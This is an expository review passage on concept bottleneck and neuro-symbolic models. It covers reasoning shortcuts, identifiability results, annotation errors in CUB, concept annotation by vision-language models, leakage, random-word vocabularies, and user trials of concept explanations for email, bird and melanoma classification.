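Some tasks have no shortcuts. If the label is the sum of the two digits instead of its parity, pairs of identical digits have ten different sums, the even numbers from 0 to 18, so the model must use a different value for each digit. If the training data also contain every pair, only one label predictor then gets all the sums right. In the parity task, identical digits always have an even sum, so those pairs don't help the model tell one digit from another.

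This argument holds only if the network processes each digit separately. A network that processes both at once could label a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6, which have the same sum.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove a general result about *identifiability*, which here means that the training labels determine the concepts and the rule up to reordering and renaming. They first count the deterministic joint shortcuts, in which the same true concepts always lead to the same predicted ones. If there are none, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. The theorem has three main assumptions:

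- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The label predictor gains nothing from hedging. If it gives different labels to two concept combinations, a mixture of the two never makes it more certain of a label than it is for the combinations themselves.

Digit addition illustrates the assumption about hedging. If the network divides its probability between the digit pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), DeepProbLog divides the probability between the sums 1 and 2. Neither sum can then have probability 1, so hedging lowers the score.

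The theorem doesn't apply when the picture doesn't contain enough information to identify the concepts, for example when a badly written digit could be a 1 or a 7, or when a parked van hides the pedestrian. It also doesn't apply when the concepts don't determine the label because the vocabulary is incomplete, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers normal.

The theory also assumes that the model has the same set of possible concept values as the world it describes. Marconato and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what happens when the two sets differ. They expect researchers will have to extend the theory before it can cover large language models, many of which have no separate concept encoder and label predictor.

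### What models learned in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on 42,000 pairs of MNIST digits, without annotating the digits. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with false detections and missed cases. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the model's values to the true digits as well as possible, so that different names for the same digits wouldn't lower the score. To score the rule, they fed correctly annotated digits, renamed in the same way, into the label predictor.

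| Task and model | Labels | Concepts | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Addition: bottleneck without entropy term | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Sum parity: bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Sum parity: self-explaining network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Sum parity: Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Sum parity: DeepProbLog, rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |

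On addition, the bottleneck learned both the digits and the rule from labels alone, as the theorem predicts. But it did so only with an entropy term in the training objective, which rewards a model for spreading its predictions over all the concept values. Without this term, the label score stayed at 0.98 while the concepts and the rule became much worse. The theorem concerns models with a perfect fit, and a label score of 0.98 evidently isn't close enough to guarantee good concepts.

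On sum parity, no model learned the digits. Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns the concepts together with a table of rules, used only two of the ten digit values. Its concept score of 0.07 is what a model would get if it perfectly separated even digits from odd ones but used only one digit value for each group. Such a model matches one even digit and one odd digit, each with an F1 score of 1/3, and scores 0 on the other eight, so the average is (2 × 1/3) / 10 ≈ 0.07.

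Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions first. Separating odd from even takes two values, while reading the digits takes ten. DeepProbLog did better on concepts because it had the correct rule, but it still got most of them wrong.

The problem appeared in computer-generated scenes as well as with digits. Each scene had two to four objects, and the label depended on their shapes, colours, materials and sizes. An unsupervised bottleneck scored 0.99 on labels, 0.19 on concepts and 0.01 on the rule.

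### A test with digits in an unseen order

To find out whether shortcuts matter for new pictures, Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. They also varied the supervision. Concept labels gave the true digit for each picture, and rule supervision trained the label predictor on correct digits together with the right answer.

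| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Labels, familiar order | Labels, unseen order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correct answer for every pair in the unseen order is "odd", so a score of 0.01 means the model was almost always wrong. Random guessing would not produce this result, but one would expect it from a model that had learned to subtract parities.

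Concept labels alone did not solve the problem, because the model could identify the digits and still use a rule that fails on new combinations. Rule supervision alone did not help either, because the label predictor was trained on real digits, but the concept encoder's outputs did not match them.

Only full supervision of both halves worked, and even then the learned rule was unreliable. Given the annotated digits for the unseen order, the label predictor scored 0.69 on average, and its score varied widely between runs. The good label score may therefore overstate how well these models learned the rule.

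### Remedies and their gaps

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, and they improved every measure in Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments. But in the worst case, a developer would have to annotate every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the annotated combinations and still assign the wrong concepts to the rest. A network that processes each digit separately avoids this problem, since what it learns about a 4 in one pair applies to all other pairs. Separate processing is harder for street scenes, where software must first find each object.

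A developer who supplies the rule can also make it stricter. In the driving example, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding that a red light and a green light cannot appear together. If the training data include pedestrians at green lights, the network can no longer report those pedestrians as red lights. But this only works when there is a suitable fact to add, and there is none to add to the rules of arithmetic.

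Training on several tasks with the same concepts can achieve a similar effect. Suppose a model learns addition from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. If it must also decide whether the first digit is greater than the second, this reading fails, since 3 is greater than 2 but 1 is not greater than 4. The model could still read 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, with 4 and 5 misread as before, because 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 is greater than 1.

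Predicting the product as well as the sum still allows a wrong reading, because reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Marconato and colleagues are therefore not quite right that these two tasks leave only the intended reading. Combining all three tasks does rule out every wrong reading. The example shows how easy it is to miss a shortcut, even in a problem with four digits.

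Other remedies need no annotations. Reconstruction adds a second network that has to redraw the picture from the concepts. In principle this rules out the parity model, because "0" doesn't specify which of five digits to draw. But in the experiments it did not improve the concepts or the rule, possibly because the second network also received numbers meant to describe the handwriting style, which could have encoded the digit itself.

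Contrastive learning trains the model to give the same concepts to altered copies of a picture and different concepts to different pictures. It consistently stopped models from merging digits but did not improve their concept or rule scores. A model can keep the digits apart and still assign them inconsistently.

Prototypes are more promising. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, represent each concept by the average representation of a few labelled examples. If z is the representation of a new picture and m_c the prototype of concept c, the model predicts

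p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²).

The closer a picture is to a concept's prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. In an ordinary network, a picture without concept labels affects training only through the rule. With prototypes, its effect also depends on how much it resembles the labelled examples, so it is harder for the network to learn to classify a 4 as a 0.

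With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on another synthetic task, Kand-Logic. The method assumes that pictures of each concept form their own cluster in the representation, which is much easier for digits than for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report better concepts on real driving pictures, but according to Marconato and colleagues, neither prototypes nor full concept labels eliminated all shortcuts there. These tests supplied the correct rule, so they don't show whether prototypes would prevent joint shortcuts.

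### Making a model uncertain about doubtful concepts

Models tend to be confident in their concepts even when those concepts are wrong. If a developer cannot remove a shortcut, it would help if the model at least assigned low confidence to the affected concepts. Marconato and colleagues explain one cause of this overconfidence with a task in which a model is given two digits, each 0 or 1, and must output whether they differ. A model with a shortcut can answer correctly while classifying every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

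The labels fit both readings equally well, so a suitably uncertain model, shown a picture of a 1 and a 0, would give 50% probability to (1, 0) and 50% to (0, 1). But many models predict each digit independently. If such a model gives each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it also gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% to each of (1, 1) and (0, 0), which lead to the wrong label. Training therefore pushes the model to choose one reading with confidence, whether or not that reading is right.

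The bears method avoids this by training several concept encoders in a way that favors different solutions. If one encoder labels pedestrians as red lights and another labels red lights as pedestrians, their averaged predictions are highly uncertain about both concepts but not about green lights. Five to ten encoders are usually enough. A developer can then ask people to annotate only the uncertain concepts. Agreement among the encoders is weaker evidence, since they may all have found the same shortcut.

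### The symbol grounding problem

Reasoning shortcuts are a modern form of a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. As *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts, Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where definitions lead to more symbols but never to the things they stand for.

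Harnad's proposed solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to perception and build the rest from them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as a hybrid of symbolic AI and neural networks. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), the network links names to objects, and the symbolic part combines the names into more complex expressions.

A neuro-symbolic model has this structure, but it can still learn the parity shortcut, in which "0" is connected to pictures of all the even digits. Marconato and colleagues describe the failure with Harnad's distinction between discrimination and identification. Discrimination means giving different symbols to different things, and identification means giving each thing the right symbol. The parity model discriminates well enough to get every label right, but it doesn't identify the digits.

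The two problems differ, though. Harnad wanted symbols whose meaning doesn't depend on an interpreter, while a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the ones a person had in mind. Such a match could still leave Harnad's question open, because people supplied the digits, the labels and often the rule. For someone reading an explanation, the match is what matters, since it determines whether "7" refers to a seven.

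## Concepts labelled or named by another model

Few datasets come with concept annotations, because people have to produce them by hand. CUB took about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, 312 for each photograph. To add a concept, someone has to go through every photograph again. Developers of many recent bottleneck models therefore get their annotations from another AI model. Researchers usually judge these annotations against human ones, which also contain errors.

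### Errors in the bird annotations

One online worker without bird expertise annotated each CUB photograph. Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. They smooth out such disagreements by taking a majority vote within each species, but this also labels features the photograph doesn't show, like the striped chest of a bird seen from behind, and erases real differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

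*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species-wide annotations with the workers' original ones. The two agreed on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs, and on only 84% of the pairs that workers were most certain about. Some of the disagreement comes from the workers' mistakes. For example, one worker annotated a bird's body and tail in a photograph that shows only its head.

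A model whose predictions exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% on the species-wide annotations. Koh and colleagues' bird models reached 97%, probably because they predict what is typical of a species, whether or not the photograph shows it. A model could even get perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and outputting its 112 annotations, without detecting any of the concepts in the photograph.

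Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the species from the workers' annotations alone. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and a network may detect finer detail than yes-or-no annotations record. To find out where the extra accuracy comes from, the researchers restricted how much of the photograph could influence each concept value.

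| Area each value can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species identified from the concept values |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the information about the species evidently came from outside a small patch. Some of the loss is to be expected, because a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. The unrestricted network also differed in other ways.

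Even with small patches, the model did not always respond to the right part of the image. With species-wide annotations, the strongest response was near the head 80% of the time for head concepts, but near the body only 18% of the time for body concepts. The model often used the head instead, because a head that identifies the species also predicts every other annotation. Training on the workers' original annotations raised the figure for the body to 46%, but the figures for the tail and legs were only 8% and 4%.

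A final test blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. In a concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's probability by only 0.034 on average, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and the concept list would have given a reader little indication of why.

### How a model annotates the pictures

The automatic pipeline has three steps:

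1. *A language model proposes concepts.* The developer asks it, for each label, what people would typically see. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) then discards phrases of more than 30 characters and near-synonyms of phrases it has already kept. For CIFAR-100, this reduced the average from 26.4 concepts per label to 17.5.
2. *A vision-language model annotates the training pictures.* The usual choice, CLIP, converts pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. The value of concept j for picture x is the cosine similarity cos(E_V(x), E_T(t_j)), where E_V(x) is the picture's vector and E_T(t_j) is the vector of the phrase t_j.
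3. *The developer trains a bottleneck on these annotations.* The label predictor is usually linear, often with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

Three well-known designs differ in what the vision-language model supplies. LaBo ("language in a bottle"; Yang et al., 2023) and the label-free bottleneck (Oikarinen et al., 2023) use CLIP. The vision-language-guided bottleneck (Srivastava et al., 2024) uses Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a phrase.

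| Design | Annotations | Use |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | Similarity scores | The label predictor receives them directly, so CLIP must also process every new picture |
| Label-free | Similarity scores | A concept encoder learns to reproduce them |
| Vision-language-guided | Yes or no, with a box around each detection | A concept encoder learns the yes-or-no values, and the boxes help to filter out weak detections |

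The proposed vocabularies contain strange entries even after filtering. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) reports "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice" in published vocabularies for birds. A photograph can't show a voice, but CLIP still computes a similarity score for the phrase.

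### Comparing automatic and human annotations

Debole and colleagues tested the annotations separately from the vocabulary by giving every model the concepts that people had defined for three datasets. Shapes3D has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to predict whether a scene contains a red pill. In CelebA, the model predicts gender from 39 concepts, and in CUB it predicts the bird species from 112. Besides CLIP and Grounding DINO, they tested LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about pictures.

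The table gives each annotator's precision (the share of its reported concepts that are correct) and then its recall (the share of the true concepts that it found), both averaged over concepts.

| Annotator | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

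CLIP's figures are inflated because the researchers used human annotations to choose the score at which each concept counts as present. Debole and colleagues think the labelling models did badly on Shapes3D because its artificial scenes look unlike the models' training images. The models should otherwise recognise colours and simple shapes.

Grounding DINO's result on CUB is surprisingly good. If the comparison used the usual species-wide annotations, a detector that reported only the concepts visible in each picture should often have differed from them, as the workers' labels did. LLaVA-Phi3 had an advantage because its prompt named the picture's label before asking about the concept, so it could have answered using learned information about the species.

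Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the automatic annotations and compared them with an ordinary bottleneck trained on human ones. Each cell gives the label score (F1) followed by the concept score.

| Bottleneck | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 annotations | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
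| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Vision-language-guided | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On Shapes3D, the label-free model had a label score of 0.96 but a concept score of 0.31. The paper defines the concept score as the area under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. That area is the probability that a model ranks a random picture with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.31 would mean the model did worse than chance, which the paper doesn't explain.

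*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 for the label-free model on Shapes3D, with the same label score of 0.96. This suggests that the earlier, low figures are a different measure, possibly the area under a precision-recall curve. Guessing would then score only the share of positive cases, about 14% on Shapes3D, so 0.31 would be poor but better than guessing.

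| Bottleneck | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Label-free | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Vision-language-guided | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| All human annotations | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The gap between labels and concepts is smaller on this measure, but it remains. The label-free model still predicts gender in CelebA almost perfectly, even though its concepts are much less accurate than the ordinary bottleneck's.

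A model can predict labels well even when its concepts are misnamed, because their values still contain useful information. In the label-free model for Shapes3D, the value of "green object" also responded to lime objects and to green and lime floors and walls. A label predictor can combine 42 such mixtures to find a red pill, but a reader who sees "green object" in the explanation will expect the image to contain one.

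To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They predicted the label from the first concept, then the first two, and so on, once with the model's concept values and once with the human annotations. Leakage is the average amount by which the model's values outscore the annotations, divided by the largest amount possible. If predictions from the annotations always scored 0.4 and those from the model's values 0.7, the leakage would be (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

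By this measure, leakage on Shapes3D was 0.81 for LaBo and 0.64 for the label-free model, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary bottleneck. On CelebA, it was 0.92 for the vision-language-guided model and 0.99 for the one that used LLaVA-Phi3, whose prompt had named the label. But even the ordinary bottleneck scored 0.41 there, so better annotations alone would not prevent leakage. On CUB, all the automatic models scored 0.02 or less. This is only weak evidence that their concepts are better there, because a model that predicts labels poorly, as LaBo did, also gets a low leakage score.

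### Better annotators, or a few human annotations

Debole and colleagues did not test larger vision-language models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, because of the computing power they need. CLIP dates from 2021, and current models are far more capable, so the study doesn't show how well automatic annotation can work today. The follow-up doesn't show this either, since its automatic bottlenecks still use CLIP and Grounding DINO.

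It tests a different remedy, which is to have people annotate 340 pictures. For a new picture, the method estimates each concept from the annotated pictures whose vectors are most similar, where the similarity of vectors z and z′ is

K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

and α and ρ are constants fitted to the data. The method, a Gaussian process, also estimates its own uncertainty, which determines the concepts that people annotate next. It uses CLIP's vectors to find similar pictures but doesn't rely on CLIP's judgement about any single concept.

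On Shapes3D, with 340 annotated pictures (0.71% of the training data), the method had a concept F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the label-free model and 0.77 for an ordinary bottleneck trained on the same number of annotated pictures. On CUB, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.48 and 0.70 for those two models, and only slightly more than the vision-language-guided model's 0.79. On a set of skin-lesion pictures, where CLIP's vectors are less suitable, the method scored 0.67 and all three automatic bottlenecks scored 0.42.

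### Why random words can work

The published versions of the automatic models use larger vocabularies than Debole and colleagues did. For CUB, the label-free model has 370 concepts, the vision-language-guided model has 723, and LaBo has at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary improves label accuracy by preserving more information about the picture, regardless of what the concepts mean.

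Suppose, for example, that a picture's representation consists of two numbers, a and b, and that the label depends only on a. Two random words unrelated to the label have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their values are a + b and a − b. The label predictor can add these values and divide by 2 to recover a exactly.

If the representation f has d numbers and each row of the matrix T is the direction of one word, the concept values are Tf. When T has d linearly independent rows, a linear label predictor can reproduce any linear classifier of f from these values. With fewer independent rows, some information about f is usually lost.

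Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with two useless vocabularies: random strings of letters, such as "yeoxs", and words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Linear bottlenecks with either vocabulary identified more than 85% of the pictures in ImageNet100, a set of photographs with 100 labels. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings hardly changed the bottlenecks' accuracy.

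They trace the problem to models that compute both the concepts and the label with linear layers. If W_c is the matrix for the concepts and W_f the one for the label, the score is

W_f(W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x),

which is the same as that of a single linear layer. Tapli and colleagues therefore call the concepts mathematically redundant. This goes somewhat too far, because the values could still be accurate and their contributions informative. But a high label accuracy is no evidence that they are.

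One proposed solution is to add a non-linear step to the concept encoder, which makes accuracy depend on the vocabulary. With this step, replacing sensible concepts with irrelevant ones reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 from about 85% to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the irrelevant concepts still carry a great deal of information.

Another response is to limit how many concepts each decision can use. Recovering a direction from random words usually takes many of them. In a space with 500 dimensions, five random directions capture on average only 5/500, or 1%, of another direction's squared length. Training can improve on this by choosing the most useful five from thousands, but a sensible concept that already points in the right direction can be enough by itself. Srivastava and colleagues therefore treat a label predictor with many non-zero weights as a sign of leakage. Debole and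 colleagues object that the number of non-zero weights also depends on how the developer trained the label predictor. Using few concepts doesn't rule out leakage either, because even one continuous value can encode the label.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a test of the vocabulary before training. For each picture, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, convert the scores into probabilities p_j that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

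H = −Σ p_j ln p_j.

If all 100 concepts fit equally well, H is ln 100 ≈ 4.61. H is lower if a few concepts fit much better than the rest, as we would expect when the vocabulary suits the pictures.

| Vocabulary | ImageNet100 | Places365 (scenes) | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible concepts | 3.66 | 3.08 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.55 |

The test clearly separates sensible from useless vocabularies on the first two datasets. On CUB, the difference is small, even though people chose its concepts for birds. Low entropy shows only that the vision-language model scores some phrases as better matches for a picture than others, and those scores can be wrong.

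Tapli and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier that uses the full representation. On ImageNet100, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier. They warn that such models need further tests for leakage. Imitation may lead the label predictor to use any extra information in the concept values, though it doesn't change the values themselves.

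Label accuracy is also a poor basis for choosing between sensible vocabularies, because even useless ones can be accurate. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that a general, predefined vocabulary outperformed concepts from a language model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on four networks. The paper attributes this to false associations in the language model's lists. That may be right, but the scores alone can't show which vocabulary describes the pictures better. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a control, which at least shows how much accuracy the meaning of the concepts adds.

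### Discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

Instead of starting with names, a developer can search a network's representation for concepts and then have another model name them. A common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a representation a as a longer list of numbers h, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds a from that list:

h = max(0, W_e a + b_e), â = W_d h + b_d.

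Training chooses the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ h_i.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt representation, and the second penalises using many units at once. Each unit has a direction, the matching column of W_d, which ideally stands for a single concept. The objective does not require that concept to be one that people recognise.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024), by Rao and colleagues, applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. It names each unit after the word whose CLIP vector is most similar to the unit's direction, and trains a linear label predictor on the units. The developer can reuse the named units for many tasks, since discovering them doesn't depend on the task labels.

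This procedure always returns the nearest word, even if no word fits. Suppose a unit responds to white birds on water and the closest word in the list is "swan". The explanation for a photograph of a white pelican would then contain "swan", even though the unit responded as it normally does.

A language model can also read examples that activate a unit and then name the unit. The examples that activate it most strongly may be unrepresentative. For instance, if a unit is active for 1,000 pictures, and the 20 strongest show red cars but 500 of the others show fire engines, the name "red car" is wrong for at least half of the pictures. A fair test would need pictures that were not used to choose the name, including some that activate the unit weakly or not at all.

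There is still little evidence on whether automatic names pass such tests. Rao and colleagues judge their own names to be appropriate and consistent. Debole and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because a developer can't choose its vocabulary in advance, so it has no matching set of human annotations. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) names clusters in a language model's representation instead of autoencoder units. Another language model writes a name of two to six words for each cluster, based on the cluster's most frequent words, four passages and the most likely next words. The paper treats these names more cautiously, calling them "hypotheses for inspection", and doesn't use them to measure how well the discovery worked.

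*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names its concepts, then collects yes-or-no annotations for each name on pictures where the concept is active and pictures where it isn't. It trains a new bottleneck on these annotations. Each new unit therefore has to match its name on the annotated pictures, whereas the original unit only had to resemble it. If a model supplies the annotations, the new unit will also learn that model's mistakes.

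## Whether people decide better with concept explanations

A list of correct concepts may not help its reader make better decisions. To test this, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without the list, but many studies measure something else. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) asked users of a bird-identification app about several kinds of explanation. They tended to prefer prototypes to concepts, because prototypes draw boxes around the relevant parts of the bird in the user's photo. This preference is useful to an app designer, but it doesn't show that anyone identifies more birds correctly. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants had to work out the network's answer, so someone could do well by reproducing all its mistakes.

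A person with concept explanations should decide better than a person without help, and also better than a person who sees only the model's label. Otherwise the concepts add nothing. It also matters whether the person notices the model's errors. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases. If a person is right in a share r of those cases and a share w of the others, their overall accuracy is

0.8r + 0.2w.

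Someone who always accepts the model's answer has r = 1 and w = 0, and so scores 80%. Overall accuracy can therefore rise because people follow the model more often, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

### A trial with emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people, several times as many as in earlier trials. 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows, which look similar. Each person judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was right on eight of them.

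The participants worked under one of four conditions:

- *No support*: they saw only the email or photograph.
- *Label only*: they also saw the model's answer.
- *Fixed concepts*: they saw the answer and six concepts, in blue boxes if the model had detected them and in grey boxes if not.
- *Editable concepts*: they could also click on a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the answer changed.

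The concepts were clearer in the bird task than in the email task. Most people can see whether a bird's chest is striped, even though few know the two sparrows. Email concepts such as "time pressure" and "operational tone" are partly a matter of opinion. When two of the researchers independently annotated the test items, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts and 74% of the email concepts.

Participants saw the boxes but not how strongly the model detected each concept. The label predictor also uses these strengths, so the same six boxes can appear with different answers. The instructions explained this.

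### More correct answers, but few extra errors caught

| | Model alone | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 80% | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| All birds | 80% | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds the model got right | 100% | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

With the emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant difference among them. With the birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. But neither differed significantly from the label-only group, which weakens the evidence for concepts. The best groups were only three percentage points more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer from the model.

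Concepts did help with the emails that the model got wrong. People shown fixed concepts classified 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people shown only the label (p = 0.047). The unaided group did about as well as the group with fixed concepts, so the concepts seem to have kept people from being misled by a wrong label. Editable concepts had no significant advantage over labels on these emails, which is odd if bottlenecks are useful because people can edit them.

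People saw no such benefit on the birds that the model got wrong. Those with editable concepts classified 60% of these birds correctly, while the overall figures imply about 70% for the unaided group and between 50% and 60% for the other two groups. All three of the other groups scored lower than the unaided group, but the differences are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain on birds came from people following the model when it was right.

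### Who corrected the concepts

People mostly used the editing feature as intended. With the birds, they changed 33% of the concept values that the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. With the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did, 30 of 86 with the birds and 31 of 87 with the emails.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy on the birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Self-selection may explain part of this difference. People who click on the boxes may be more motivated or look more carefully, and might have done better than average with any kind of support. The label-only group still included its least motivated members, because that condition offered no way to identify them.

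Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out the people who never edited did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails. Their detailed results make this reply less convincing. They divide the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the unaided group's odds. Leaving out the people who never edited raised this ratio from 1.98 to 2.69 with the birds and from 1.65 to 2.04 with the emails.

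Among people who edited concepts, the odds of a correct answer were 2.9 times as high for birds where they changed a concept as for birds where they didn't. This comparison is more informative because differences in motivation between people can't easily explain the result, although the same person may edit more when paying closer attention. With the emails, editing a concept made no significant difference.

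### When the support is likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are more likely to help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people actively use the editing feature. These are reasonable hypotheses, but the trial can't separate the first two, because the bird task was less familiar than the email task and also had clearer concepts. A trial with unfamiliar items and vague concepts would help to separate them.

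The trial also gave the model favourable conditions. It used two possible labels and only six concepts, fewer than the 8 to 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. Bogani and colleagues used only photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird, and checked the annotations by hand. A bottleneck for 200 species would have far more concepts, many of them not visible in the photograph. But people would probably be less sure of their own answers and have more to gain from help.

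Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people who started the bird task because they failed attention checks or left the page too often. Most of those who failed the attention checks were in the unaided group. The researchers then assigned later participants to the groups that needed more people instead of at random. The results were the same among the first 400 people, who were all randomly assigned, but that analysis doesn't correct for the uneven exclusions. If the unaided people who remained were unusually attentive, the trial may underestimate the benefit of support.

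### Trials with doctors

Doctors already know the concepts and have their own opinions about the diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Their model looks for signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs. The clinicians worked first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation that named the signs and marked them on the picture.

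The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw only the model's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The model had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test set, so the clinicians probably rejected much correct advice.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a more favourable result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 pictures each. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well (p = 0.013). But they saw the same pictures both times, always with the explanation second, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. A control group that saw only the diagnosis both times would have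 shown how much.

The model in the follow-up also had an extra output layer, which learned to diagnose from pictures with and without annotated signs. This made its diagnoses more reliable on new pictures, but may have let them depend on things the explanation didn't list.

### Corrections by real people

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also studied skin conditions, with 12 participants who had expertise in dermatology. Seven corrected at least one concept. Every participant could edit concepts, so the study can't show whether editing them was better than seeing the label alone.

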